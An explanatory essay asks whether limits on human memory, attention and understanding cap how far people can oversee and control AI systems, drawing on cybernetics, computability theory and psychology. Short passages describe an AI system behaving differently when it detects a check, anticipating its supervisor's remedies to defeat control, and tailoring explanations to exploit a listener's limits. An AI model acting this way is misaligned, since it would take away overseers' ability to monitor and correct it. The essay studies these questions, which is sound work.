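# Do human cognitive limits set a ceiling on the AI systems people can understand and control?

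## What is being claimed, and about what kind of size?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people monitoring an AI system, judging what it does and being able to intervene in time. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and most plans for using AI safely rely on it. But people can read, remember and check only so much, and AI systems have grown quickly. Some researchers conclude that there is a comprehension ceiling, a point beyond which people can no longer understand a system well enough to oversee it. Others expect oversight to grow along with the systems, because overseers can use tools, many of them AI. Much of this disagreement depends on what "grown" and "understand" mean, and both words have several meanings that are easily confused.

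### Models, training and agents

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text and produces text one fragment of a word at a time. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a number for its strength. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

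The parameter values come from training. The network starts with random parameters. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every fragment that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next fragment and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats over an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this pre-training stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute, the total amount of calculation, rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a small network with a long training run can use as much as a large one with a short run. Developers then refine the model in post-training, using selected examples and rewards for good outputs.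 After this stage, many recent models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in words, before they answer.

Engineers write the code that trains a language model and choose its data, but the model's behaviour comes from parameters set during training. If a model declines to explain how to pick a lock, there is usually no line of code that tells it to. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the contrasting example of a fixed tic-tac-toe program, whose behaviour a person can verify by reading its source code. Reading a language model's code would show how the network multiplies its numbers, but very little about what it will say. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a remark by Judge, Nitzberg and Russell that such behaviour is not "legible (yet) by examining the program code and its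 massive array of tuned parameters". The "yet" leaves room for interpretability research, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. The model inside is the same sort of network, but developers wrap it in software that passes its output to a tool, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats until the task is done. If someone asks it to fix a bug, for example, the agent opens the files, makes an edit, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. This matters for oversight because an agent may send an email or delete a folder before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's answer does nothing until a person acts on it.

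### Large in what sense?

A system can be large in its internals, measured by parameter count. It can be large in ability, meaning that it does work its supervisor could not do. The difference in ability between supervisor and system is the capability gap. And it can be large in volume, the amount of work it does per hour. At the frontier all three have tended to rise together, which is probably why people talk about them as one thing, but it is not unusual for a system to be large in one way and not in another.

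*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through in detail the case of a hospital tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. Nobody could trace a scan through the network's internals, because an image network typically has millions of parameters. But the task is still within human ability, since a radiologist can look at the scan and see whether there is blood, and the volume of scans in a hospital is low enough for people to review.

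Ability can rise while the parameter count stays the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from bigger models alone. In 2025, systems that work through long chains of thought reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which few of the people who might have to supervise such systems could solve themselves. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger and usually larger "teacher". Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. A cap on parameters therefore limits ability only loosely, if at all.

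The clearest example of volume exceeding human limits is a non-AI system, the low-level control of a car's fuel injection, which Manheim and Homewood (2025) point to in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Engineers understand this simple system thoroughly, but it runs far too fast for a person to watch and correct. Coding agents raise a slower version of the same problem, since any competent programmer might follow a ten-line change but could not follow a thousand of them in an afternoon.

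There may be separate limits on people's ability to read a system's internals, judge its work and keep up with it, and a system could exceed one limit without exceeding the others. Evidence that nobody can read a network's parameters does not by itself show that a radiologist can no longer check the scan.

### Understanding, managing and control

Understanding a system means being able to explain or predict what it does. Managing it means directing it and keeping track of it. Controlling it means being able to prevent or reverse outcomes. In ordinary life, control does not strictly require management, and management does not strictly require understanding, though people often assume that they do.

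Anyone who has run a department of specialists is familiar with managing work they don't understand. Anthropic now reports how much of its own research its model Claude "leads", which it defines as completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, course-corrects and approves the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues observe that this definition does not require the human to understand the work. A manager supervising this way could know exactly what each agent is working on and still have no idea whether the results are right.

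Some control is also possible without understanding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people need not review every action or understand every internal computation, so long as limited permissions and independent authorisation keep the important activity within bounds that people can assess. An agent with no outside connection cannot email anyone, whatever goes on in its parameters, provided the barrier holds. Conversely, a developer cannot recall a model's parameters after publishing them for download, however well the developer understands the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may be useless against an agent whose actions are irreversible.

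The literature uses "control" and "oversight" inconsistently. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during operation, and use "oversight" for detecting failures, repairing them and creating incentives against them. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" for both monitoring and intervening. The difference can change what a claim means. Someone who says that oversight of a fast system is impossible may mean only that nobody can watch it live, a problem engineers solve in a fuel pump by fixing its limits in advance. Manheim and Homewood explain that such limits are sufficient only if the designers can formalise the relevant scenarios. This is routine for a pump, but nobody knows how to do it for a general-purpose agent, so human judgement has to fill the gaps, and the people judging need to understand enough to notice a failure.

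"Control" also has a wide range of meanings. Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car halts immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives to a rest stop because it infers that the passenger wants a toilet. Under delegated control, it needs no command and stops at a gym because exercise would do the passenger good. Yampolskiy counts all four as control, but it would be odd to say that the passenger prevented or reversed anything in the delegated case.

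### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet for it to do so. An interdisciplinary seminar adopted these conditions the following year in its report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

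The overseer needs causal power, meaning a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. On a factory robot, that might be a stop button, though one that does not work is only a pseudo-option. With a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the committee can disregard the recommendation. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what an intervention would achieve. The third requirement is self-control, the capacity to decide on an action and follow through with it, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. That person may fail even with all the necessary controls and information. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions,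 meaning that they actually want to reduce the risk.

Size affects some of these conditions more than others. Opaque internals and superior ability both threaten epistemic access. High volume wears down the overseer's attention, and speed can remove causal power, since the damage may be complete before anyone acts. The system's size has little to do with whether the overseer means well.

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer needs to know only enough to meet their own objectives, which is far less than they would need to explain a network's parameters. The AI Act requires that overseers can understand a high-risk system's capabilities and limitations, but Bodkin and colleagues complain that it does not specify how well. Supplying more information does not always help. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes developers giving people more explanation than they can process, after which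 people fall back on intuition or follow the AI's advice. Some of this is surely due to bad design rather than a limit of the human mind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers of agents mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate from the quality of the system. Failures with a poor interface therefore don't show that reviewers would fail with a better one.

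According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. If a system left its overseer without one of these, the basis for blaming the overseer would be doubtful, even though they had signed the approval.

### A strong claim and a practical one

The strong form of the ceiling claim is that people cannot control a system that no human can understand. Yampolskiy defends a similar claim, that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, and cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, for an early version of the worry. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines incomprehensibility as the impossibility of any human completely understanding a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian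 and colleagues use the theory of computation to reach a related conclusion, that strictly containing a superintelligence would require simulations that are infeasible in theory and in practice.

These statements depend heavily on the words "fully", "completely" and "strict". Yampolskiy deliberately takes the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average and easy cases for future work. He also holds that anything short of 100% safety is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. That position is coherent, but it sets a very demanding standard. One claim he quotes in support is that nobody can fully test even a simple piece of code, yet people evidently have useful control over a great deal of ordinary software. His argument applies to the systems people use now only if partial understanding gives no worthwhile control, and much of the disagreement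 is about whether that is true.

The weaker, practical form of the claim is that past some point, even without superintelligence, oversight takes more time or skill than people have. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too difficult for experts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. The paper notes that the first widely adopted products were chat, images and short bursts of code, which people can check in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, some tasks become cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify, and firms have a private incentive to deploy agents on them anyway. The model is theoretical and does not measure when this starts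 to happen.

A simpler model, in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), makes the mechanism easy to see. Let G be the number of outputs that need checking, V the available human capacity, and κ the human effort that each output takes. A share m of the checking is mechanical and scales freely. When human capacity falls short of the load,

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG).

With m at 0.2 and enough people for half the human load, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If output doubles and the number of people doesn't change, the share drops to 0.4. At ten times the output it is 0.24, and it never falls below 0.2, the part that machines check. Harder work enters through κ, since an output that takes a specialist a week uses far more capacity than one that takes a minute. The practical ceiling is therefore a gradual decline in coverage as output grows, rather than a fixed cutoff. The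 formula measures how much is checked, not how many mistakes are caught, so reviewers who choose the riskiest outputs could do better than the share suggests.

The two responses to the ceiling change different terms of that formula. One is to limit the systems by keeping them smaller or slower, running fewer of them, or building them to be legible, so that a person can follow how they reach their results. This holds down G or κ. The other is to extend oversight by training more reviewers, giving them better tools, or using scalable oversight, the family of methods meant to let a weaker supervisor reliably supervise a stronger system. This raises V or m, or reduces the work each check takes.

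## Why might a limit on understanding be a limit on control?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed the popular belief that people can always step in and correct a machine because they made it. He cited a checkers program that learned to beat the person who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

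Wiener was willing to grant that people can understand any machine they are able to build "sooner or later", but he worried that they would understand it only after it had finished its task, when they could no longer prevent anything. He therefore wanted people's understanding of their machines to develop in step with the machines' performance. Otherwise people could be too slow to stay in control, like a driver who sees a wall but can't stop before hitting it. Even when a machine is easy to understand, the information people need to control it can come months too late. Wiener imagines a bottle factory that runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

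He also saw that an operator can have a working off-switch and not know when to use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles can't stand up because they can't feel where their limbs are. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such an operator has causal power without epistemic access.

So far this is an argument about time. To conclude that some systems are too complex for people to control, one needs more premises, and the full argument goes roughly like this:

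1. To control a system, people must understand what it is doing soon enough to correct it.
2. The more varied a system's behaviour is, the more understanding this takes.
3. Human understanding has a limit, which does not rise when systems become more complex.
4. Nothing else can do the work of that understanding, whether a simplified explanation or an automatic check.

If all four premises hold, and systems keep getting more complex, people eventually lose control of them. Each premise has some merit, but I do not know of a version of the argument in which all four are true without qualification.

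### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The usual support for the claim that varied behaviour is harder to control is a law from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked it out in the 1950s, and Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991) is a later reprint of one of his papers on it. "Variety" means the number of different states something can be in, which is convenient to count in bits. Two possible states make 1 bit, four make 2 and eight make 3. A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances so as to keep an outcome where it should be, such as a thermostat or a supervisor. In the form that *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives, with the symbols spelled out, the law is

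V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator).

Suppose an AI agent can go wrong in four ways. A supervisor sees which fault has occurred and picks one of four remedies. Each cell of the table gives the result, and the supervisor wants result A.

| | Remedy 1 | Remedy 2 | Remedy 3 | Remedy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Fault 2 | B | A | D | C |
| Fault 3 | C | D | A | B |
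| Fault 4 | D | C | B | A |

The faults have a variety of 2 bits. A supervisor with all four remedies, also 2 bits, can always choose the one that leads to A, which leaves 2 − 2 = 0 bits of variety in the outcome. Without remedies 3 and 4, the supervisor can still get A after faults 1 and 2, but after faults 3 and 4 the only possible results are C and D. Even the best policy then leaves two different outcomes, or 1 bit. With a single remedy, all four outcomes occur, so the supervisor does not reduce the variety at all.

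Understanding matters here because the supervisor has to tell the faults apart. If faults 1 and 2 look the same, a supervisor with all four remedies will sometimes choose the wrong one and get B. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a controller's variety accordingly depends on its power to intervene, how often it can intervene, and whether its decision-making uses the power it has.

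Several recent papers apply the law to AI agents. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a one-off audit is the wrong kind of regulator for a fleet of agents, because the fleet keeps producing new behaviour after the audit ends. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports a view among practitioners that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of agents, so machines should handle the variety while people set the boundaries and remain responsible for the consequences. Both uses of the law are reasonable, but neither is a calculation, and *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* describes its own as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". A proof would require counting the ways an agent can go wrong and the ways a reviewer can respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly defines a "capability-control gap" as the capability of AI systems minus people's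 capacity to control them, but neither quantity has an agreed scale. The paper notes that even a widening gap does not show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have been stronger than necessary.

Sources also disagree about what sort of law this is. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls it a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an online notebook page, calls it a very simple theorem of information theory with profound consequences. I think both descriptions are fair. The law holds for the table above because I filled it in so that no outcome appears twice in any column. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page by Heylighen and Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, states the general assumption that responding in the same way to two different disturbances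 produces two different results. The law follows from this assumption, but a regulator can manage with less variety when the assumption is false.

An emergency stop is a familiar case where it is false. The stop is a fifth remedy that halts the agent and leaves everything in the same safe state, whichever of the four faults occurred. The supervisor doesn't get A, since the work remains undone, but a safe halt may be good enough. The supervisor then needs to know only whether a fault has occurred, not which one. That is a single bit of information, though Wiener's ataxia patient shows how hard even one bit can be to get.

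Even where the assumption holds, a regulator needs variety only for differences in outcome that matter. If the supervisor is equally content with A and C, remedies 1 and 2 are enough for all four faults. A thermostat likewise needs less variety because any temperature between, say, 19 and 25 degrees will do. Constraints also reduce the variety a regulator needs, by limiting which faults can occur. If an agent's permissions make faults 3 and 4 impossible, the same two remedies always produce A, which is the basic argument for deliberately constrained systems.

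Some disturbances also fade without any response, as when thick walls even out the temperature of a house. Heylighen and Joslyn add a term K for this buffering:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator) − K.

They reject the popular version of the law, that a controller must have at least as much variity as whatever disturbs it, because it leaves out K. Their counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated world of foods and poisons using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. I would not rely too heavily on this example, since a species can survive the loss of a great many bacteria. But it does show that the number of things that might happen is a poor guide to how much a controller must be able to do. That depends on the variety of harmful faults that reach the supervisor.

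### Must a controller contain a model?

Ashby's law is mainly about having enough responses. A later theorem seems more closely related to understanding. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that regulating a system requires making a model of it, a step engineers had regarded as optional. If they were right, a supervisor who could not form a model of an AI system could not regulate it well.

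Conant and Ashby give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The hunter's brain has to produce a movement that hits the bird even though the bird's angle, the wind and the light all vary. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. They then prove that the simplest optimal regulator always does the same thing when the system is in the same state. They call this mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions a model. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* uses the example of a thermostat that measures the fluctuating temperature outside. The outside temperature is the system and the thermostat is the regulator. The thermostat counts as a model if the outside temperature determines what it does.

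To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. If it shifted slightly toward the action that produces the more common outcome, outcomes would be more predictable overall, so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without changing that outcome.

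This proves much less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, and say only that these are "unnecessarily complex". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) suggests that their paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on a piece of mathematics. He considers the claim false if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. A supervisor who presses the stop button whatever happens also satisfies Conant and Ashby's definition, since "always stop" is a mapping too. And because they measure success by predictability, a regulator that reliably produced the same disaster would score perfectly.

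More careful results in the same area don't support the strong reading either. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever an agent keeps things within some acceptable range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them with new information. This covers every good regulator, but the model is part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) presents the internal model principle from control engineering as the rigorous statement closest to Conant and Ashby's idea. According to this principle, under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them. To cancel a steady hum completely, for example, a controller needs something inside it that oscillates at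 the same frequency. The principle concerns perfect cancellation, and the copy is of the source of the disturbance, which may be far simpler than the whole system.

The founders of cybernetics also thought that regulators could work without seeing inside everything they regulate. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* credits both Ashby and Wiener with the view that the internal make-up of a complex system is often inaccessible or irrelevant.

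I find another part of Conant and Ashby's paper more useful for thinking about oversight. They distinguish regulation that responds to errors from regulation that responds to causes. When a cow's blood cools, a reflex makes its body produce more heat. Sensors in its skin also detect cold air and trigger this response before the blood cools. Regulation that responds to errors can never be perfect, because an error has to occur first, whereas regulation that responds to causes can in principle prevent every error.

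Someone who judges an AI system only by its results is like the cow without its skin sensors. That is tolerable for a badly worded email, since people can notice the error and fix it, but much worse for an action that nobody can undo. The premise that control requires understanding is therefore too strong for ordinary mistakes and closer to the truth for irreversible ones. Wiener anticipated the irreversible case and offered a different remedy, writing that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

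### Can the system explain itself?

If a system is too complicated to follow, people might ask it for an explanation. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy argues that this must sometimes fail for advanced systems. His main argument is that a large network's decision may depend on billions of weighted factors. An explanation that reports them all is just a copy of the model, and one that leaves some out is not fully accurate.

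Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage lender whose network considers 100 facts about each applicant. An applicant could not make sense of a list of all 100 facts and the network's weights. The lender could name only the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different if it had been based on those two alone. Yampolskiy thinks no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable.

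Yampolskiy supports this with an argument from data compression. There are fewer short strings than long ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a compressed version of the data and model behind a decision, some decisions will have no short and exact explanation. An AI system could make only decisions that compress well, but it would then sometimes have to pass over the best one. Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. If decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, he reasons, some decisions have no explanation.

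A perfectly accurate explanation might still be too complex for the person who receives it to understand. Someone could in principle convert a neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements and read every line without understanding the whole. Yampolskiy compares people who ask a superintelligence for its reasons to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and gets a simplified answer or a story about a stork. He expects humans to be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. He thinks limited memory and attention make the practical limit much lower.

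I think the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because an incomplete explanation can still be accurate. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that the same application with £5,000 more income would have succeeded. That leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it may be exactly true, and the lender can confirm it by running the network again. Yampolskiy's own chess example supports the same point. A program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12, and a good player can check the moves without knowing how the program found them.

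The mathematical arguments have a similar gap. The counting argument shows that some strings cannot be compressed, but not that the decisions people care about are among them. Useful decisions usually exploit some regularity in the world, and regularity makes things compressible. The Gödel argument turns decisions into conjectures, which Yampolskiy acknowledges may not preserve their meaning. A decision that a computer has made also has a complete derivation in the record of the calculation, though the claim that the decision was right might lack a proof.

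If every usable explanation is selective, someone has to choose what it includes. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could tailor its explanations to a particular listener's limits and exploit those limits. A listener who could not have produced the full explanation may have trouble noticing what was left out.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another hope is that a program could do the checking, but a theorem proved by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 limits what such a program could achieve. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

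The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program will ever delete the customer database. For any program P, one could write a new program that first runs P without access to the database and then deletes the database. The new program deletes the database if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore be used to find out whether any program finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible, so no perfect checker can exist. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar argument about strictly containing a superintelligence.

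This rules out a general checker for all programs. People can still prove that one particular program leaves the database alone, and engineers can make such proofs easy by writing programs in a restricted form. They can also use a checker that sometimes gives no verdict, and refuse to run any program it doesn't clear. Many programming languages already work this way. The compiler, which translates the programmer's text into something the machine can run, rejects any program it can't show to follow certain rules, including some harmless ones.

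Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single run of a network with fixed parameters and a maximum input length. The network always finishes, and the number of possible inputs is finite, so a checker could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many. With inputs of 1,000 text fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has about 4,700 digits. The obstacle is the amount of work, which a better method might reduce, whereas no method can get around Rice's theorem where it applies.

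The theorem is also odd support for a claim about human limits, since it would apply just as much to a supervisor far more intelligent than the system. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such theorems, concludes that the deductive ones rule out 100% guarantees of security, and that some others are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. Ordinary software has no such guarantee either, so these theorems don't settle whether something less than a full guarantee is good enough.

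### Airliners, companies and nearly separate parts

The most natural objection to a comprehension ceiling seems to me to be that people can divide the work of understanding between them. Each person's capacity is limited, and psychologists have measured some of the limits. No single person understands a modern airliner. The people who design the turbine blades may know very little about the flight software, and the pilots could build neither, yet airlines run safe flights every day. The head of a large company could not do most of the jobs in it, but large companies mostly do what their managers intend.

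In Ashby's formula, the regulator's variety is that of the whole organisation, not just one person. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and they say a group can have it as well as a person. They also distinguish levels of control, in which someone can lose control of details but keep control of what matters more. For example, a chief executive who couldn't reconstruct the accounts can still decide which products to sell.

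"The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), by Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gives the classic account of why it helps to divide a complex system into parts. Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. Over a short period, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over a longer period, the others affect it, but only through their overall behaviour. A person can therefore study one part closely and summarise the rest in a few facts.

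Simon illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers, whose watches each have about 1,000 pieces. One assembles the whole watch in a single run, and if the telephone rings, the unfinished watch falls apart. The other makes stable subassemblies of about ten pieces and then joins them, so he loses little work when interrupted. Dividing a device into separate parts saves just as much work for someone trying to understand it. If 100 on-off switches all affect one another, there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings to consider, about a million trillion trillion. If the switches form ten separate groups of ten, there are 10 × 2¹⁰, or 10,240, and ten people could each study one group.

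### How AI systems differ

People can understand an airliner part by part because it was designed that way. Engineers specified what each part had to do and how it should connect to the others, and they tested each part on its own. Training sets a neural network's parameters without any such plan, and ordinary training does not require each function to be located in a separate part of the network. Networks may have understandable parts anyway, but experiments would have to establish that. Simon wrote that if there are important complex systems without this kind of structure, they may largely escape our observation and understanding.

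An airliner also doesn't model its supervisors, so a crack in a wing doesn't become harder to find when an inspector looks for it. A capable AI system may have a lot of information about the people who supervise it, and it could behave differently when it detects a check. In the table of faults and remedies, the supervisor chose a remedy after the fault occurred. Suppose instead that the system can predict the remedy before the fault occurs. Every column contains all four outcomes, so the system could bring about any of them by producing the right fault. A supervisor with four remedies would then have no more control than a supervisor with one.

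Conant and Ashby's theorem has the same weakness. It assumes that the probabilities of the system's states are stable, or at least change slowly. A system that adapts quickly to its regulator would violate that assumption.

People want a machine to be intelligent enough to help them and also completely subservient, but Wiener thought they could not have both in full. He compared this to slavery in ancient Rome, where a clever Greek philosopher must often have directed the actions of a less intelligent master rather than obeyed his wishes.

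The company is an awkward case for this counter-reply, however, because nobody designed the employees, they know a great deal about their managers, and some of them cheat. Companies usually manage this well enough through audits, divided responsibilities and the threat of prosecution. So a supervisor can control something that models it, at least when the two are fairly evenly matched. An embezzler works at about the same speed as an auditor and has reason to fear prison. Companies also depend on most of their staff being broadly willing to do the job. Chin and colleagues treat this as a condition of control separate from variety. The goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole, and an organisation could have all the variety it needs and still lose control because its members were working against it.

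## How much can one person take in, hold in mind and supervise?

The argument for a ceiling depends on human understanding having a fixed limit. Psychologists have measured several limits, and most are surprisingly low. But these measurements may understate what people can do in practice, because measuring a limit cleanly usually means taking away the notes, habits and tools people normally use to get around it.

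### Working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind while using it. The famous estimate of about seven items comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). In one experiment described in the paper, people listened to lists at one item per second and then repeated them. They could repeat about nine binary digits (ones and zeros), but only about five one-syllable English words.

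A binary digit carries 1 bit of information, while a word drawn from a pool of 1,000 carries about 10. The five words therefore contained more than five times as much information as the nine digits. Miller concluded that memory holds a limited number of chunks, or familiar units, almost regardless of how much each chunk contains. What counts as a chunk depends on what a person has already learned. A beginner in Morse code hears separate dots and dashes, but with practice hears letters, then words, then whole phrases.

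Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that the true capacity is only three to five chunks. On this view, people score higher when a test lets them rehearse or group the items. Experimenters can prevent rehearsal by making people repeat one word while the items appear. Cowan illustrates grouping with the letters "fbicbsibmirs". Twelve separate letters are too many for most people to remember, but an American who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember.

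Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that short-term memory is limited by how quickly memories fade rather than by how many fit, and that every task has its own limit. This dispute is largely about why people forget, so it makes little difference to someone reviewing a system with hundreds of unfamiliar parts.

### Variables that interact

Remembering four things is easier than working out how they affect one another. Suppose an AI agent makes more mistakes on long tasks, but only when it has web access. Task length and web access then interact, and a reviewer has to consider them together. If the pattern holds only for unfamiliar software, the reviewer has three interacting variables to consider.

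In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many interacting variables people can handle at once. They asked 30 academics to complete partial descriptions of interactions shown in bar graphs. Participants had to consider all the variables together, so they could not easily split a problem into smaller ones. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Halford's team concluded that the limit is about four variables.

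What people do when a task exceeds their limit is as relevant to oversight as the limit itself. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that an overloaded worker may get stuck or, more seriously, revert to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. A reviewer who gets stuck will probably ask for help, but one who has simplified the problem without realizing it may approve the result.

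In the experiment, people struggled to consider five variables at once on one kind of puzzle, but they might still be able to solve five-variable problems with a better method. Halford's further claim that people would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world goes too far, because mathematics students routinely calculate in five dimensions by writing down the coordinates and handling them one at a time.

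The way data are arranged affects what people notice, even when there are very little data. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, showed people bar graphs for 15 seconds and asked what they noticed. One graph had four bars, showing the battery life of two phones on audio calls and on video calls. Oddly, one phone lasted longer on video, the more demanding task. When the bars that revealed this were far apart, 58% of viewers missed it, compared with 32% when the same bars were next to each other. Another graph showed two children's heights at three ages, and one child had shrunk. With one arrangement of the bars, 46% of viewers failed to notice this, compared with 13% with the other.

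Four values should fit in working memory, so the difficulty was probably in comparing them. They allow six pairwise comparisons, which people seem to make slowly, perhaps one at a time. The designer of a reviewer's screen therefore has a lot of influence over what the reviewer misses. Boger and Franconeri point out that a dishonest designer could use the same technique to guide people to the wrong pattern.

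### Ten bits per second

How fast can information get through a person at all? Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the figure at about 10 bits per second. They count how many different actions a person could have chosen between in a given time. For an advanced typist at 120 words a minute, the calculation is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

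A character of English text counts for only about 1 bit because the language is so predictable. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure includes only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a key slightly harder adds no bits, because it doesn't change the text.

The figure stays low even when finger movement is excluded. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking, so perception can be timed separately from movement. One record-holder spent about 5.5 seconds looking. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. The sense organs collect something like a billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of them.

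Ten bits per second is a very rough figure. Zheng and Meister's own table runs from about 5 bits per second for simple choices to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. The result also depends on what one counts. Speech carries about 39 bits per second measured by its sounds but only about 13 measured by its words, according to estimates collected in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).

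Another objection is that the estimate leaves out unconscious processing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but notes that including processes such as walking could give much higher rates (*Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, Case Western Reserve University news, 2025). This matters less for oversight than for brain science. An experienced reviewer may sense that something is wrong before being able to explain it, but still has to decide consciously what to do.

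A more serious problem for oversight is that bits measure the range of choices, not how hard it is to choose. A decision to approve or reject a piece of work counts as 1 bit, even if it takes a week to make. The throughput figure therefore helps to estimate how long a person needs to absorb a report, but not how long they need to judge it.

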